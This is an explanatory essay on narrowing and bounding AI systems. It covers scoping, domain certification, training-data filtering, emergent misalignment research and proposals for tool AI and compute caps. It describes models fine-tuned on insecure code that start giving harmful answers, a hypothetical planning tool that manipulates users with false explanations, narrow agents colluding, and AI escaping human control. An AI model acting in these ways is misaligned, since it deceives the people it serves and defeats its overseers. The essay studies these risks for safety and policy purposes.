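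A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 exposed a different weakness. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a taxi run by Cruise, General Motors' driverless car company. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually the safe response when something goes wrong, but the taxi did so without detecting that she was underneath.

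### What each enforcer can observe

Users, makers, regulators and the systems themselves have each failed to keep a system safely within its limits, partly because each has different information.

| Enforcer | What it can observe | A failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User | The actual patient or road, including things the system can't register | Drivers stopped watching the road while Autopilot was on |
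| Maker | Records of use from every customer, and the system's design | Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for |
| Regulator | Documents, test results and accident reports | NHTSA closed its first Autopilot investigation in 2017 without finding a defect |
| The system | Its own inputs | Cruise's software misclassified a crash and dragged a pedestrian |

Of these, only the user can notice something that nobody designed the system to detect, as the Navy corpsman did when he recognised the danger of vomiting blood. But the more often users see the system work correctly, the less reason they have to watch it, so a system that rarely fails can have worse supervision than one that fails every day.

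A maker whose product is connected to the internet is in the best position to see when its use drifts outside the approved limits. Tesla could tell what kind of road its cars were on. Builders of expert systems in the 1980s often had to wait for users to write to them, and the Navy's corpsmen did not report most of their cases. But the maker also loses the most by enforcing a limit, since customers value a product less when it refuses to work. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver on Autopilot had reached for his phone, and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Such verdicts come only after someone has died, but they make it more expensive for makers to leave enforcement to customers.

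A regulator has less reason to overlook misuse, but depends heavily on what makers disclose. About three weeks after the Cruise crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because, it said, Cruise had withheld information about the dragging. The Autopilot recall came more than seven years after the Williston crash. One difference is that California could withdraw the permit Cruise needed to operate, whereas drivers already owned their Teslas and NHTSA had to build a case for a defect.

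A system can enforce a limit without being affected by fatigue or sales pressure, provided that someone has defined the limit in terms of the system's inputs. A car can check its position against a map thousands of times a day. MYCIN had no comparable way to check whether a patient's illness was within its knowledge, and the cholera case passed every check it had. When the boundary depends on meaning rather than location, the system needs much of the knowledge it lacks just to recognise that it has crossed the boundary.

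## Making a general-purpose model narrow

MYCIN had no concept of fluid loss because nobody had put one in. A language model, by contrast, picks up medicine, law, chemistry and programming whether or not the final product needs them, because its developers pretrain it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in enormous amounts of text. They then fine-tune it, training it further on a much smaller set of examples to shape how it responds. A company that wants a narrow assistant usually takes a finished model and suppresses most of what it can do.

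Developers can also intervene earlier or cut the model down afterwards. These methods differ in what they remove.

| Method | What it takes away | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoping | Answers to requests outside the domain | Nearly all of the model's knowledge |
| Domain certification | Answers that look unlike the domain's usual text | All of the knowledge, and any mistake that reads like normal text for the domain |
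| Filtering the training data | Text on a chosen subject, before the model can learn from it | Every other subject, and the ability to use the missing facts if someone supplies them |
| Building or extracting a specialist | Training outside the domain, or parts of a general model | The wanted skill, perhaps with traces of others |

### Scoping

Scoping means making a general-purpose model answer only requests within a chosen domain. Businesses have reason to want this, because some shopping assistants were giving customers coding advice. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models with Circuit Breakers*, compared several scoping methods. They sorted tasks into categories, such as judging whether a film review is positive, summarising news and solving arithmetic word problems. In each experiment they chose some categories for the model to accept and others for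 it to reject, then tested it on those categories and on others not included in the scoping examples.

The simplest way to narrow a general-purpose model is a system prompt that tells it to answer only certain kinds of request and decline the rest. Developers can also fine-tune the model to answer accepted requests correctly and to reply "I cannot answer that" to rejected ones. A variant, preference training, pairs each request with both an answer and a refusal and trains the model to favour the right one.

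Two other methods use the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while reading a request. A probe is a small separate classifier that uses those numbers to determine whether the model should answer. Circuit breakers train the model to keep its activity nearly the same for accepted requests but push it at right angles to its original direction for rejected ones, so that the model produces repetitive nonsense instead of an answer.

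Yunis and colleagues tested three families of models and concluded that system prompts were "very insufficient". The table shows how some of the other methods did in one experiment with a small Mistral model. The domain was six kinds of classification and writing task. The examples of what to reject were arithmetic problems and questions about what a described function returns. The unfamiliar requests were quiz-style questions and general requests, such as one for a recipe.

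| Method | Wrongly rejected, inside the domain | Rejected, kinds used in training | Rejected, unfamiliar kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

All four methods did well on the kinds of off-topic request they had trained on, but three of them let through about half or more of the others. Developers have to use examples to teach a model where its competence ends, and the model may not recognise an off-topic request that resembles none of them. More varied examples help. When the researchers swapped the categories, so that the examples to reject covered six kinds of task instead of two, fine-tuning rejected 52% of the unfamiliar requests. The domain had changed too, so variety may not explain the whole difference, but fine-tuning also improved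 with variety in their other tests.

The probe was much better at declining requests outside the domain, but it also rejected many legitimate ones. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 requests belong to the domain and the other 100 are of an unfamiliar kind. At the rates in the table, the fine-tuned model would wrongly reject 9 requests and answer 72 that it should have declined. The probe would wrongly reject 171 and let 9 through. A shop would probably prefer the fine-tuned model, while a hospital might prefer the probe if it had staff to handle the 171 wrongly rejected requests.

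Most of the scoping methods worked quite well with as few as 128 examples, and they could restrict a model to a task as narrow as summarizing news. Circuit breakers did better than fine-tuning when the examples were few or similar to one another, but small changes in the length of training could alter their performance a lot. Yunis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with fine-tuning and probes in most cases.

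These methods remove little of the model's knowledge. A probe does not change the language model at all. Fine-tuning and preference training changed the internal activity mainly at the end of a request, just before the reply, which suggests that the model processes an off-topic request much as before and then declines it.

### A guarantee about off-topic answers

A rejection rate measured on test requests may not hold for the other requests users send. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) checked the model's answer instead of the request, which gave them a guarantee that covers every possible prompt.

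Write L(y | x) for the probability that a model L produces the exact text y when it receives the prompt x. The model has a domain certificate at level ε if

L(y | x) ≤ ε for every prompt x and every text y in a set of forbidden texts.

Emde and colleagues pair the general model with a much smaller guide model, G, which they train from scratch almost entirely on text from the domain. Like MYCIN, the guide is narrow because it was given almost nothing from outside its domain. It is too weak to answer questions well, but it can estimate how likely a piece of text is within its subject. It is not given the user's prompt.

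The general model first writes an answer y of N tokens. The system accepts it if L(y | x) is no more than 2^(kN) × G(y), where k is a tolerance the developer chooses. Otherwise it discards the answer and tries again, up to T times, and then abstains.

The guarantee follows in a few steps. On any one attempt, the system can return y only if the general model writes it and the check accepts it. If the check would accept y, then L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), so the chance of returning y is at most that too. If the check would reject y, the chance is zero. With T attempts, the chance is at most T times as large:

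probability of returning y ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

The prompt x doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so no choice of prompt can raise the limit.

For example, suppose the general model writes ten-token answers and gives each token a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 in an on-topic answer and 0.01 in an off-topic one. The general model's probability per token is therefore 2 times the guide's for the on-topic answer and 10 times for the off-topic one. With k = 2, the system allows a factor of up to 4 per token, so it accepts the on-topic answer and rejects the off-topic one. With one attempt, the system's chance of returning the off-topic answer is at most (4 × 0.01)¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴. A different prompt might lead the general model to give each token of the off-topic answer 0.03, and the answer would then pass the check. But the general model would have only a 0.03¹⁰ chance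 of writing it, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶.

Emde and colleagues suggest how a company might choose ε. A service that handles ten requests a second receives about 315 million a year, so a company that can tolerate one forbidden response a year needs an ε of around 10⁻⁹.

However, the certificate limits the probability of each forbidden text separately. Suppose an off-topic answer has 20 words and each could be any of three synonyms. That makes 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, versions of the same answer. A limit of 10⁻⁹ on each version would put no useful limit on their total probability, because the limits add up to more than 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't add up the limits over everything forbidden. Most texts probably have limits far below the worst one, so the total may well be small, but the certificate doesn't show that it is. The researchers also had to check the certificate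 on a finite collection of off-topic texts.

They tried the method on Shakespeare's plays, computing news and medical questions. With the tolerance set to reject 10% of on-topic texts, 95% of off-topic texts had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰. For medicine, they combined a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) with a guide about a fortieth of its size. Without a certificate, the general model correctly answered 73.4% of a standard set of medical research questions. The score fell to 66.7% with a certificate at 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰, where the check rejected about a third of the correct answers. The company in the example would need a level nearly as strict as 10⁻¹⁰.

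Even a perfect certificate would only make off-topic text unlikely; it wouldn't make the system safe. The guide isn't given the question, so it can't check whether an answer fits it. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax assistant that answers "Once a year," which is normal in a discussion of tax reports but terrible advice on how often to shower. The guide may also fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. In medicine, a sentence recommending ten times the correct dose could look nearly as ordinary as one with the right dose. MYCIN's advice to give a cholera patient two weeks of tetracycline would read as normal medical text, so a medical guide would have been unlikely to reject it.

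### Leaving a subject out of the training data

Researchers have also tried unlearning, which is further training meant to erase a subject from a finished model, with poor results. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude from earlier work that abilities a model gains in pretraining are extremely hard to remove. The alternative is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the subject.

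In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to remove biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. A program searched each document for suspicious terms from a list. The strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two of them, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder filter sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which could restore those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

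To measure what the filtered models didn't know, the researchers used a published set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. Each question had four options, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers therefore removed questions that models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models scored about the same as chance. They showed no apparent loss of knowledge outside biology.

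The gap also persisted after ordinary retraining. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on encyclopedia articles unrelated to the subject, the filtered models still lacked knowledge of it. Circuit breakers, which the team had applied to an unfiltered model for comparison, quickly stopped working. Companies routinely fine-tune models on their own documents, so a suppressed ability could come back unintentionally. No method has stopped every attempt by hostile users, but filtering was much harder to undo than suppression in the studies by O'Brien and colleagues and by Rathi and Radford.

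But the filtered models did well on questions about the forbidden subject when the team put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. A model that can search the web could find such passages itself. MYCIN was more strictly limited, because a doctor could enter facts only in answer to the program's questions. Filtering removes facts but leaves the general ability to understand new ones, so it limits a system only as long as the system can't get those facts elsewhere.

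Filtering also seems to be better at removing knowledge than at preventing bad behaviour. In other researchers' experiments, removing toxic text from the training data sometimes made models easier to provoke into toxic replies. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this happens because a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request, whereas detailed scientific facts come from a small share of documents. If they are right, filtering can keep knowledge of a dangerous subject out of a model but can't be relied on to make the model behave well.

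Rathi and Radford tested how precisely filtering training data could remove a model's knowledge of medicine while keeping its knowledge of biology. They filtered single tokens as well as whole documents. Filtering by document is imprecise because a page about something else may contain one useful medical sentence. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, for example, learned some basic French from short quotations in English pages.

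They measured the effect by estimating how much computing a developer would need to get an equally good model from unfiltered text. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering. The token-filtered model did no better than chance on two medical exams, and its free-form answers to health questions were a tenth as likely to be correct as the unfiltered model's. Its scores on other subjects, including biology, barely changed. The effect grew with model size, though even the largest model was tiny by current standards.

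These models are nearly the opposite of an expert system. MYCIN covered only a small part of medicine, while Rathi and Radford's filtered model covers nearly everything except medicine. Filtering out a subject can remove a known danger, but the model is still general-purpose.

Results from a very large model are less encouraging. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and modify it. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during its later training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the training text and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both from the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

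*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's test on real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have gained about 57 percentage points on the old one. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth, so most of the improvement evidently came from the rest of the training. That makes sense if attacking software depends largely on understanding it, in which case a developer can't remove much of the skill without making the model worse at programming. Timing may also matter. Rathi and Radford filtered from the beginning, whereas Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so it presumably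 kept what K3 had learned in pretraining.

Moonshot's stated aim was relative to other models. Maier reports that the company didn't want open models to advance the state of the art in hacking, and that it considered K3.1 Pro to be behind closed models already on the market. Like the MYCIN team's decision to compare the program with the faculty, this makes the standard depend on how good the others are. It doesn't set a fixed limit on hacking ability, which a minimum requirement of the sort Rushby proposed would have to do.

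### Building or extracting a specialist

If suppressing and filtering leave so much behind, developers could instead train a small model on only one domain. The guide models in domain certification are trained this way, and they perform poorly on the tasks themselves. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) investigates one reason narrow training might fail.

One experiment uses an invented task on strings of 64 binary digits. In each of four simple exercises, the network has to determine whether the number of 1s among four of the digits is odd or even. Each exercise has its own four digits, in fixed positions that the network has to discover. In the hard exercise, the network has to do the same for all 16 of those digits together.

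A network can solve the hard exercise by combining the simple ones. If the four sets contain three, two, one and no 1s, their answers are odd, even, odd and even. Two of them are odd, so the total, six, is even. Without the simple exercises, the network has to find the right 16 positions all at once. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, compared with about 635,000 ways to choose four. Finding only some of the positions doesn't help, because someone who knows 15 of the 16 digits still can't predict the answer better than a coin toss.

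In this task, a network had to train broadly to learn a narrow skill. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the hard exercise alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples. When they trained another 40 on all five exercises, 27 learned the hard one, typically within 200 million examples.

Lenat and Feigenbaum had argued that a program needs broad knowledge to handle unexpected situations. This experiment suggests that a network may need breadth even to learn its ordinary task. Expert systems avoided this problem because their builders copied rules from people who already had a broad education, so MYCIN could use rules about antibiotics without first learning chemistry.

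It is unclear how often real skills have this structure. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived", and they point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text. Skills that draw on many simpler ones, such as medical diagnosis, seem more likely to need broad training.

When broad training is necessary, developers can train a general model first and then try to extract a specialist from it. In distillation, they train a small model to imitate the large one's outputs on the chosen task. In pruning, they delete the parts of the large model that seem to matter least for the task, then train what is left to recover lost performance. Michaud and colleagues pruned a model of about a billion parameters to make a specialist in the programming language Python. This took less data than distilling a model of similar size and quality or training one from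 scratch.

They also found that after the repair training, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that had seemed least important. Apparently the model had no separate Python section that their method could find and keep. Each skill is spread across many parts, which also contribute to other skills. In the invented task, even after the researchers pruned networks as hard as they could while keeping one skill, a little retraining could often recover some of another, unwanted skill. The unwanted skill didn't come back when they first trained the networks with a penalty that pushed whole groups of connections toward zero.

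The study didn't measure what the pruned language models could do outside Python. The models were smaller and good at Python, but they might still have been able to do many other things. An expert system's builders could search its knowledge base for any mention of a subject, but developers of a neural network have to test for each ability they hope is missing.

### When narrow training changes other behaviour

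Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can also change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts giving harmful answers to questions on other subjects.

The usual demonstration involves computer code with security flaws. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports the experiment on four model families, two from OpenAI and two from the Chinese company Alibaba. For each family, it compares the original model with one version fine-tuned on insecure code and another fine-tuned on secure code, to separate the effect of the flaws from the effect of fine-tuning itself. Each version answered eight open-ended questions 30 times each, for a total of 240 answers, and another model scored how well each answer matched human values. The scores fell after training on insecure code in all four families.

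Researchers often turn such scores into a rate. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so incoherent answers don't count. The rate leaves out refusals and answers that consist of code. If a model gave 240 answers, including 40 refusals or code answers and 20 misaligned ones, its rate would be 20 out of 200, or 10%. A model that refused more often could have a higher rate while giving fewer misaligned answers, so the number of refusals matters when comparing models.

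The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model learned in pretraining. Pretraining text contains many villains, and predicting it requires the model to represent how they talk. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a pattern of internal activity in OpenAI's GPT-4o that steered the original model toward misalignment more effectively than any other pattern tested. The paper calls it the "toxic persona" because, in the pretraining data, quotations from morally questionable characters activated it most strongly. On this account, examples of insecure code are evidence about what sort of character is writing, and the model adopts that character as it learns to write the code.

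Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. When they strengthened a single pattern in a well-behaved model, up to 62% of its answers became misaligned. Adjusting such patterns in misaligned models brought them nearly back to normal. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the patterns and the behaviour changed as a result. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

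The spread is uneven, and developers may be able to predict some of it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. They also tried different training schedules, but found no strong example of one that taught the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere.

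The training examples in the main experiments were bad, so the results don't imply that every narrow fine-tune has this effect. But a company could train on bad examples by accident, since real code often has security flaws that nobody has noticed.

Adding a rule to an expert system could also change its existing conclusions, but MYCIN had no attitude toward its users that a rule about penicillin could change. A developer who fine-tunes a language model and then reruns only the cases in its domain could miss a change that appears mainly in answers on other subjects. Restricting the model to its domain makes such a change harder to find, because testers have few answers to examine when the model declines most off-topic questions. They would have to test the fine-tuned model on a wide range of subjects before adding the restriction.

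## Proposals for bounded and tool-like AI

Scoping and filtering narrow one model at a time. Several authors have instead proposed limits on advanced AI as a whole, hoping that a limited system could be very useful and much safer. They disagree about what to limit. Some would stop a system from acting, others would stop it from being good at everything at once, and Yoshua Bengio's group wants a system that understands as much as possible but has no goals.

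### Showing a plan instead of carrying it out

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tool AI in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the argument. Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

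Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two short programs that both start by calculating, from existing data, which action would most increase some quantity. The tool then displays that action, its likely consequences and some alternatives, while the agent carries the action out. If programmers write the two steps separately, they can tell from the second step which kind of program they have.

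This restricts a system's authority to act but not its knowledge. Karnofsky imagined a tool with general intelligence that could advise on any subject. MYCIN was also a tool in his sense, since it scored organisms and drugs and left the prescribing to a doctor. Karnofsky accepted that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first. But he saw no reason to expect deliberate trickery, because a program instructed to display a result isn't being instructed to maximise anything.

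*Tools versus agents* illustrates the advantage of a tool over an agent with the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI finds that it could either kill everybody or cure all diseases. An agent might carry out the first plan, but a tool would show people both and let them choose.

Choosing between a tool's plans is easy when people can tell them apart, but Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute argued that they often can't. Suppose a tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. If biologists can't work out for themselves how the protein will fold, they have to take the advice on trust. A harmful plan would then do the same damage whether people or a machine carried it out.

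An obvious remedy is to ask for plans that the user can understand, but this might require the program to predict what the user will believe after reading each possible explanation, and to choose among explanations on that basis. If it scores them by how good the final outcome is, a false explanation that gets the user to adopt a high-scoring plan could beat a true one. Yudkowsky argued that the mathematics needed to show the user a plan well might not be safe, even though the request sounds harmless in English.

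Karnofsky's two-step design suggests a partial answer. Programmers could set the report's format in advance, so that the program doesn't choose its words for their effect. Some users wouldn't understand the report, but they could refuse the plan. How well this protects them depends on whether they can test a plan before relying on it. A simple program can check a loading plan from AALPS without knowing how the planner found it, and a laboratory can try a new protein on cells and animals before giving it to patients. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest for plans that people can test only by carrying them out, such as a plan to reorganise a country's economy.

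Others objected that a tool would have to collect data, which is a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that it could work from a fixed set of data and explain what other data would be useful, leaving people to decide whether to collect it. A language model that searches the web already has more freedom than such a tool.

His two steps are also harder to separate in a neural network, where training produces the whole calculation at once. But ordinary software around the network still determines what its output can do. *Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that laws on AI agents should focus on this software, especially the permissions a developer grants, rather than on the agent's supposed judgement. An inspector can check whether a system has permission to send email or spend money. The paper also counts the system prompt among the strict limits on an agent. That seems too generous, because prompts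 did poorly at keeping models on topic in the tests by Yunis and colleagues.

### Many bounded services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested in his 2019 report on comprehensive AI services that general ability could come from a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One such task is developing new services, so the collection could grow to cover almost any kind of work without any single system pursuing long-term goals.

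For example, a city planning a bridge might use one service to draft designs, another to estimate costs and a third to look for weaknesses, with engineers and officials choosing among the results. Each service has a restricted task, and people still make the main decisions. Drexler distinguishes between completing a bounded job and pursuing an open-ended goal. He was partly predicting how AI would develop, and his model depends more on how developers divide up the work than on an inspector's measurements.

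He didn't think this removed the danger from agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that he assumes concerns about agents are important and isn't debating that.

Digital's XSEL and R1 were an early pair of such services. A larger collection could fail in more ways, even if each service did its job correctly. If another program decided which services to call and acted on the results, the collection might behave much like the single agent that Drexler hoped to avoid.

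### Avoiding a combination of three properties

In *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that the main danger comes from combining autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task and adapting to new ones) and intelligence (being good at those tasks). He defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI with all three at or above the level of the most capable humans. He wants governments to prevent anyone from building it until people know how to do so safely.

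Aguirre's proposal would let systems with only one or two of the properties continue. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous but narrow, and AlphaGo was intelligent enough to beat the best human players of the board game Go but could do nothing else. Aguirre calls such systems Tool AI, but he uses the term differently from Karnofsky. Karnofsky would call a self-driving car an agent because it carries out its own plans, while Aguirre could count it as a tool because it only drives.

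Aguirre's rule therefore gives developers some choice of restriction. They can reduce a system's generality by limiting its task, reduce its autonomy by limiting its authority to act, or leave it less capable than an expert. To enforce the rule, Aguirre proposes caps on the computing used to train and run AI. Developers of systems with all three properties would also face strict liability, which means paying for any harm even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems could qualify for protection from this liability.

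In the chapter *Engineering the future*, on the Keep The Future Human website, Aguirre would also allow people to combine limited systems. Some components might have inner workings that people can't understand, but none would be close to AGI. The combined system could be general and highly capable, provided that people made the important decisions or had a guarantee limiting what it could do. The guarantee would include a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe that number.

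The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) turns the three properties into a scheme for regulators, based on how many of them a system has to a high degree. It also sets a separate limit on compute.

| Tier | What puts a system there | Required before training | Required before deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
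| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Official approval of a numerical limit on the risk of major harm |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Official certification of a formal proof that the system meets requirements such as a permanent off switch |
| 4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap |

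Under these standards, a system has strong autonomy if it can do tasks with many steps or take complex actions in the world without much human oversight. Strong generality means a wide range of uses, good performance on tasks the developer didn't specifically train it for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at whatever the system does best, or across a broad range of tasks if the system is general.

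The institute places AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, in tier 1, for example, and OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from early 2025, in tier 2. Today's leading agents, which can carry out long software projects with little supervision, probably belong in tier 3. Placing them there would amount to a ban for now. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that formal methods can't yet give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced systems. Part of the difficulty is stating what to prove, since a property like "never resists being turned off" covers everything a system might do in the world.

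The Future of Life Institute compares Tier 2 to the rules for American nuclear power stations, whose owners must show that the chance of a meltdown is below one in a million per year. Engineers calculate this risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, because demonstrating it from operating experience would take about three million reactor-years without a meltdown. A neural network has no parts with known failure rates, so its developer would need another way to justify a risk estimate.

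The tiers also take little account of how much harm a single wrong answer can do. MYCIN would be in tier 1 at most. It is strong in intelligence, if we accept its results on meningitis, but weak in the other two properties. A program that chose wallpaper as well as a professional decorator would be in the same tier, though its mistakes would do much less harm.

### Deciding whether a system is general

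Officials can often judge a system's intelligence by comparing it with experts, and its autonomy by looking at what it does without permission. Generality is harder to measure because people can count tasks in different ways. Suppose a law defined a system as general if it did well on at least 50 of 100 listed tasks. A developer could avoid the label by limiting a system to 49 of them, or by selling two systems that each did a separate set of 49.

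An auditor would also have to decide whether to test the product or the model inside it. A bank's assistant may answer only questions about accounts even though its model can write software and discuss medicine, so testing only the product would make the system look narrower than its model is. The institute's definition can also be hard to apply because it depends on whether developers specifically trained a system for a task. For a model trained on much of the internet, there may be no clear answer.

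The institute compares its tiers to the five-level US classification of drugs. That is a reasonable reply, since regulators can make useful distinctions without an exact scale. AlphaFold is clearly narrow and o3 is clearly general. Companies would have good reason to dispute the classification of systems in between, because a single property can determine whether a system faces a safety audit or a numerical limit on risk.

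Training compute is easier to measure, but it is only a rough guide. A large model that only forecasts the weather could exceed the cap, while an efficient general-purpose model stays under it.

### Halting larger models

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies much more heavily on computing. Karnofsky criticised the same institute under its earlier name. The paper proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress toward superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while people continue to use existing AI.

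The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the Future of Life Institute's cap. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Several models were already over the upper limit when the proposal appeared, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that Scher and colleagues estimate at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

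To enforce this, intelligence agencies and police would locate existing AI chips, and inspectors would check how people used them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in about a week, so a small group could train a small model in private. Breaking the main rule by reaching the upper threshold would take about two years.

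A fixed threshold loosens over time because researchers keep learning to train equally good models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model like DeepSeek-R1 could be trained within the upper threshold after about 15 months and within the lower one after about five and a half years. If the computing needed fell to a sixth each year, those times would shorten to about nine months and a little over three years.

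For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also prohibit some research on AI methods. They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that if only computing were limited, progress would continue through better methods. The coalition might then eventually have to monitor people's home computers, which they think would be wrong even if it worked. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the prohibited research, few enough to enforce the ban through interviews and whistleblowers.

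Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until the danger is clearer before stopping, because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control its use as well as further training. They concede that their plan depends on advanced AI continuing to need large amounts of computing for training. The plan would be weaker if developers could get similar results by letting smaller models compute for longer when answering.

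The agreement would exempt safe, application-specific AI, such as self-driving cars. These exemptions restrict a system's task, while the main rule limits how people may develop new models and does not narrow existing ones. Inspectors can count operations, but deciding whether a project is application-specific takes the same kind of judgement as deciding whether it is general.

### Why a limited system might be safer

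One reason to restrict an AI system to a narrow task is that there is less to test. Showing that MYCIN's failure rate was below 1% would have taken 299 cases without a failure. A system that does 100 kinds of task needs 29,900 such cases, 299 for each kind. If it can also combine any two kinds, and each of the 4,950 pairs needs its own 299 cases, that adds about 1.5 million.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives limits on how well an agent's past behaviour can predict what it will do in new environments. Keeping an agent in familiar conditions also helps because its developer has less need to rely on such predictions.

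Restricting a system's knowledge could also protect people if the system worked against them. To escape human control, it would probably need to understand computer security, anticipate how people would respond, and obtain money or equipment. A program that knows only how to load aircraft has none of these skills. Casper and Mindermann similarly consider the risk of escape negligible for a future car that drives better than any person, because it can only drive, although it could still crash.

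*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives this argument some support. It says people might be able to operate narrow agents safely if the agents' abilities were limited enough, but warns that several narrow agents could collude. One that understood finance and another that understood computer security might together manage what neither could do alone. Keeping each system narrow would then also require limiting how the systems communicate.

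Responsibility may be clearer when a system can only advise. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) points out that when a person interprets a system's information and acts on it, responsibility is shared, whereas an agent's behaviour leads directly to the consequences. If the system's advice turns out badly, investigators can at least ask the person why they followed it. That helps after an accident, but may do little to prevent one if the person nearly always accepts the advice.

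Finally, a restriction is easier to accept if people lose little by it. The Future of Life Institute claims that tools could provide almost all the benefits expected from AGI, including safer roads and better cancer diagnosis. AlphaFold is good evidence for this claim in protein research, which has clear right answers and plenty of data, but weaker evidence for work that mixes several fields. Aguirre admits that curing every disease would take longer without AGI and calls this a real loss, but argues that people can wait for those benefits and can't undo a catastrophe.

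### A predictor without goals

Neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others). They argue that the worst dangers require all three. Their proposed Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have very few affordances and, if the design works, no goals.

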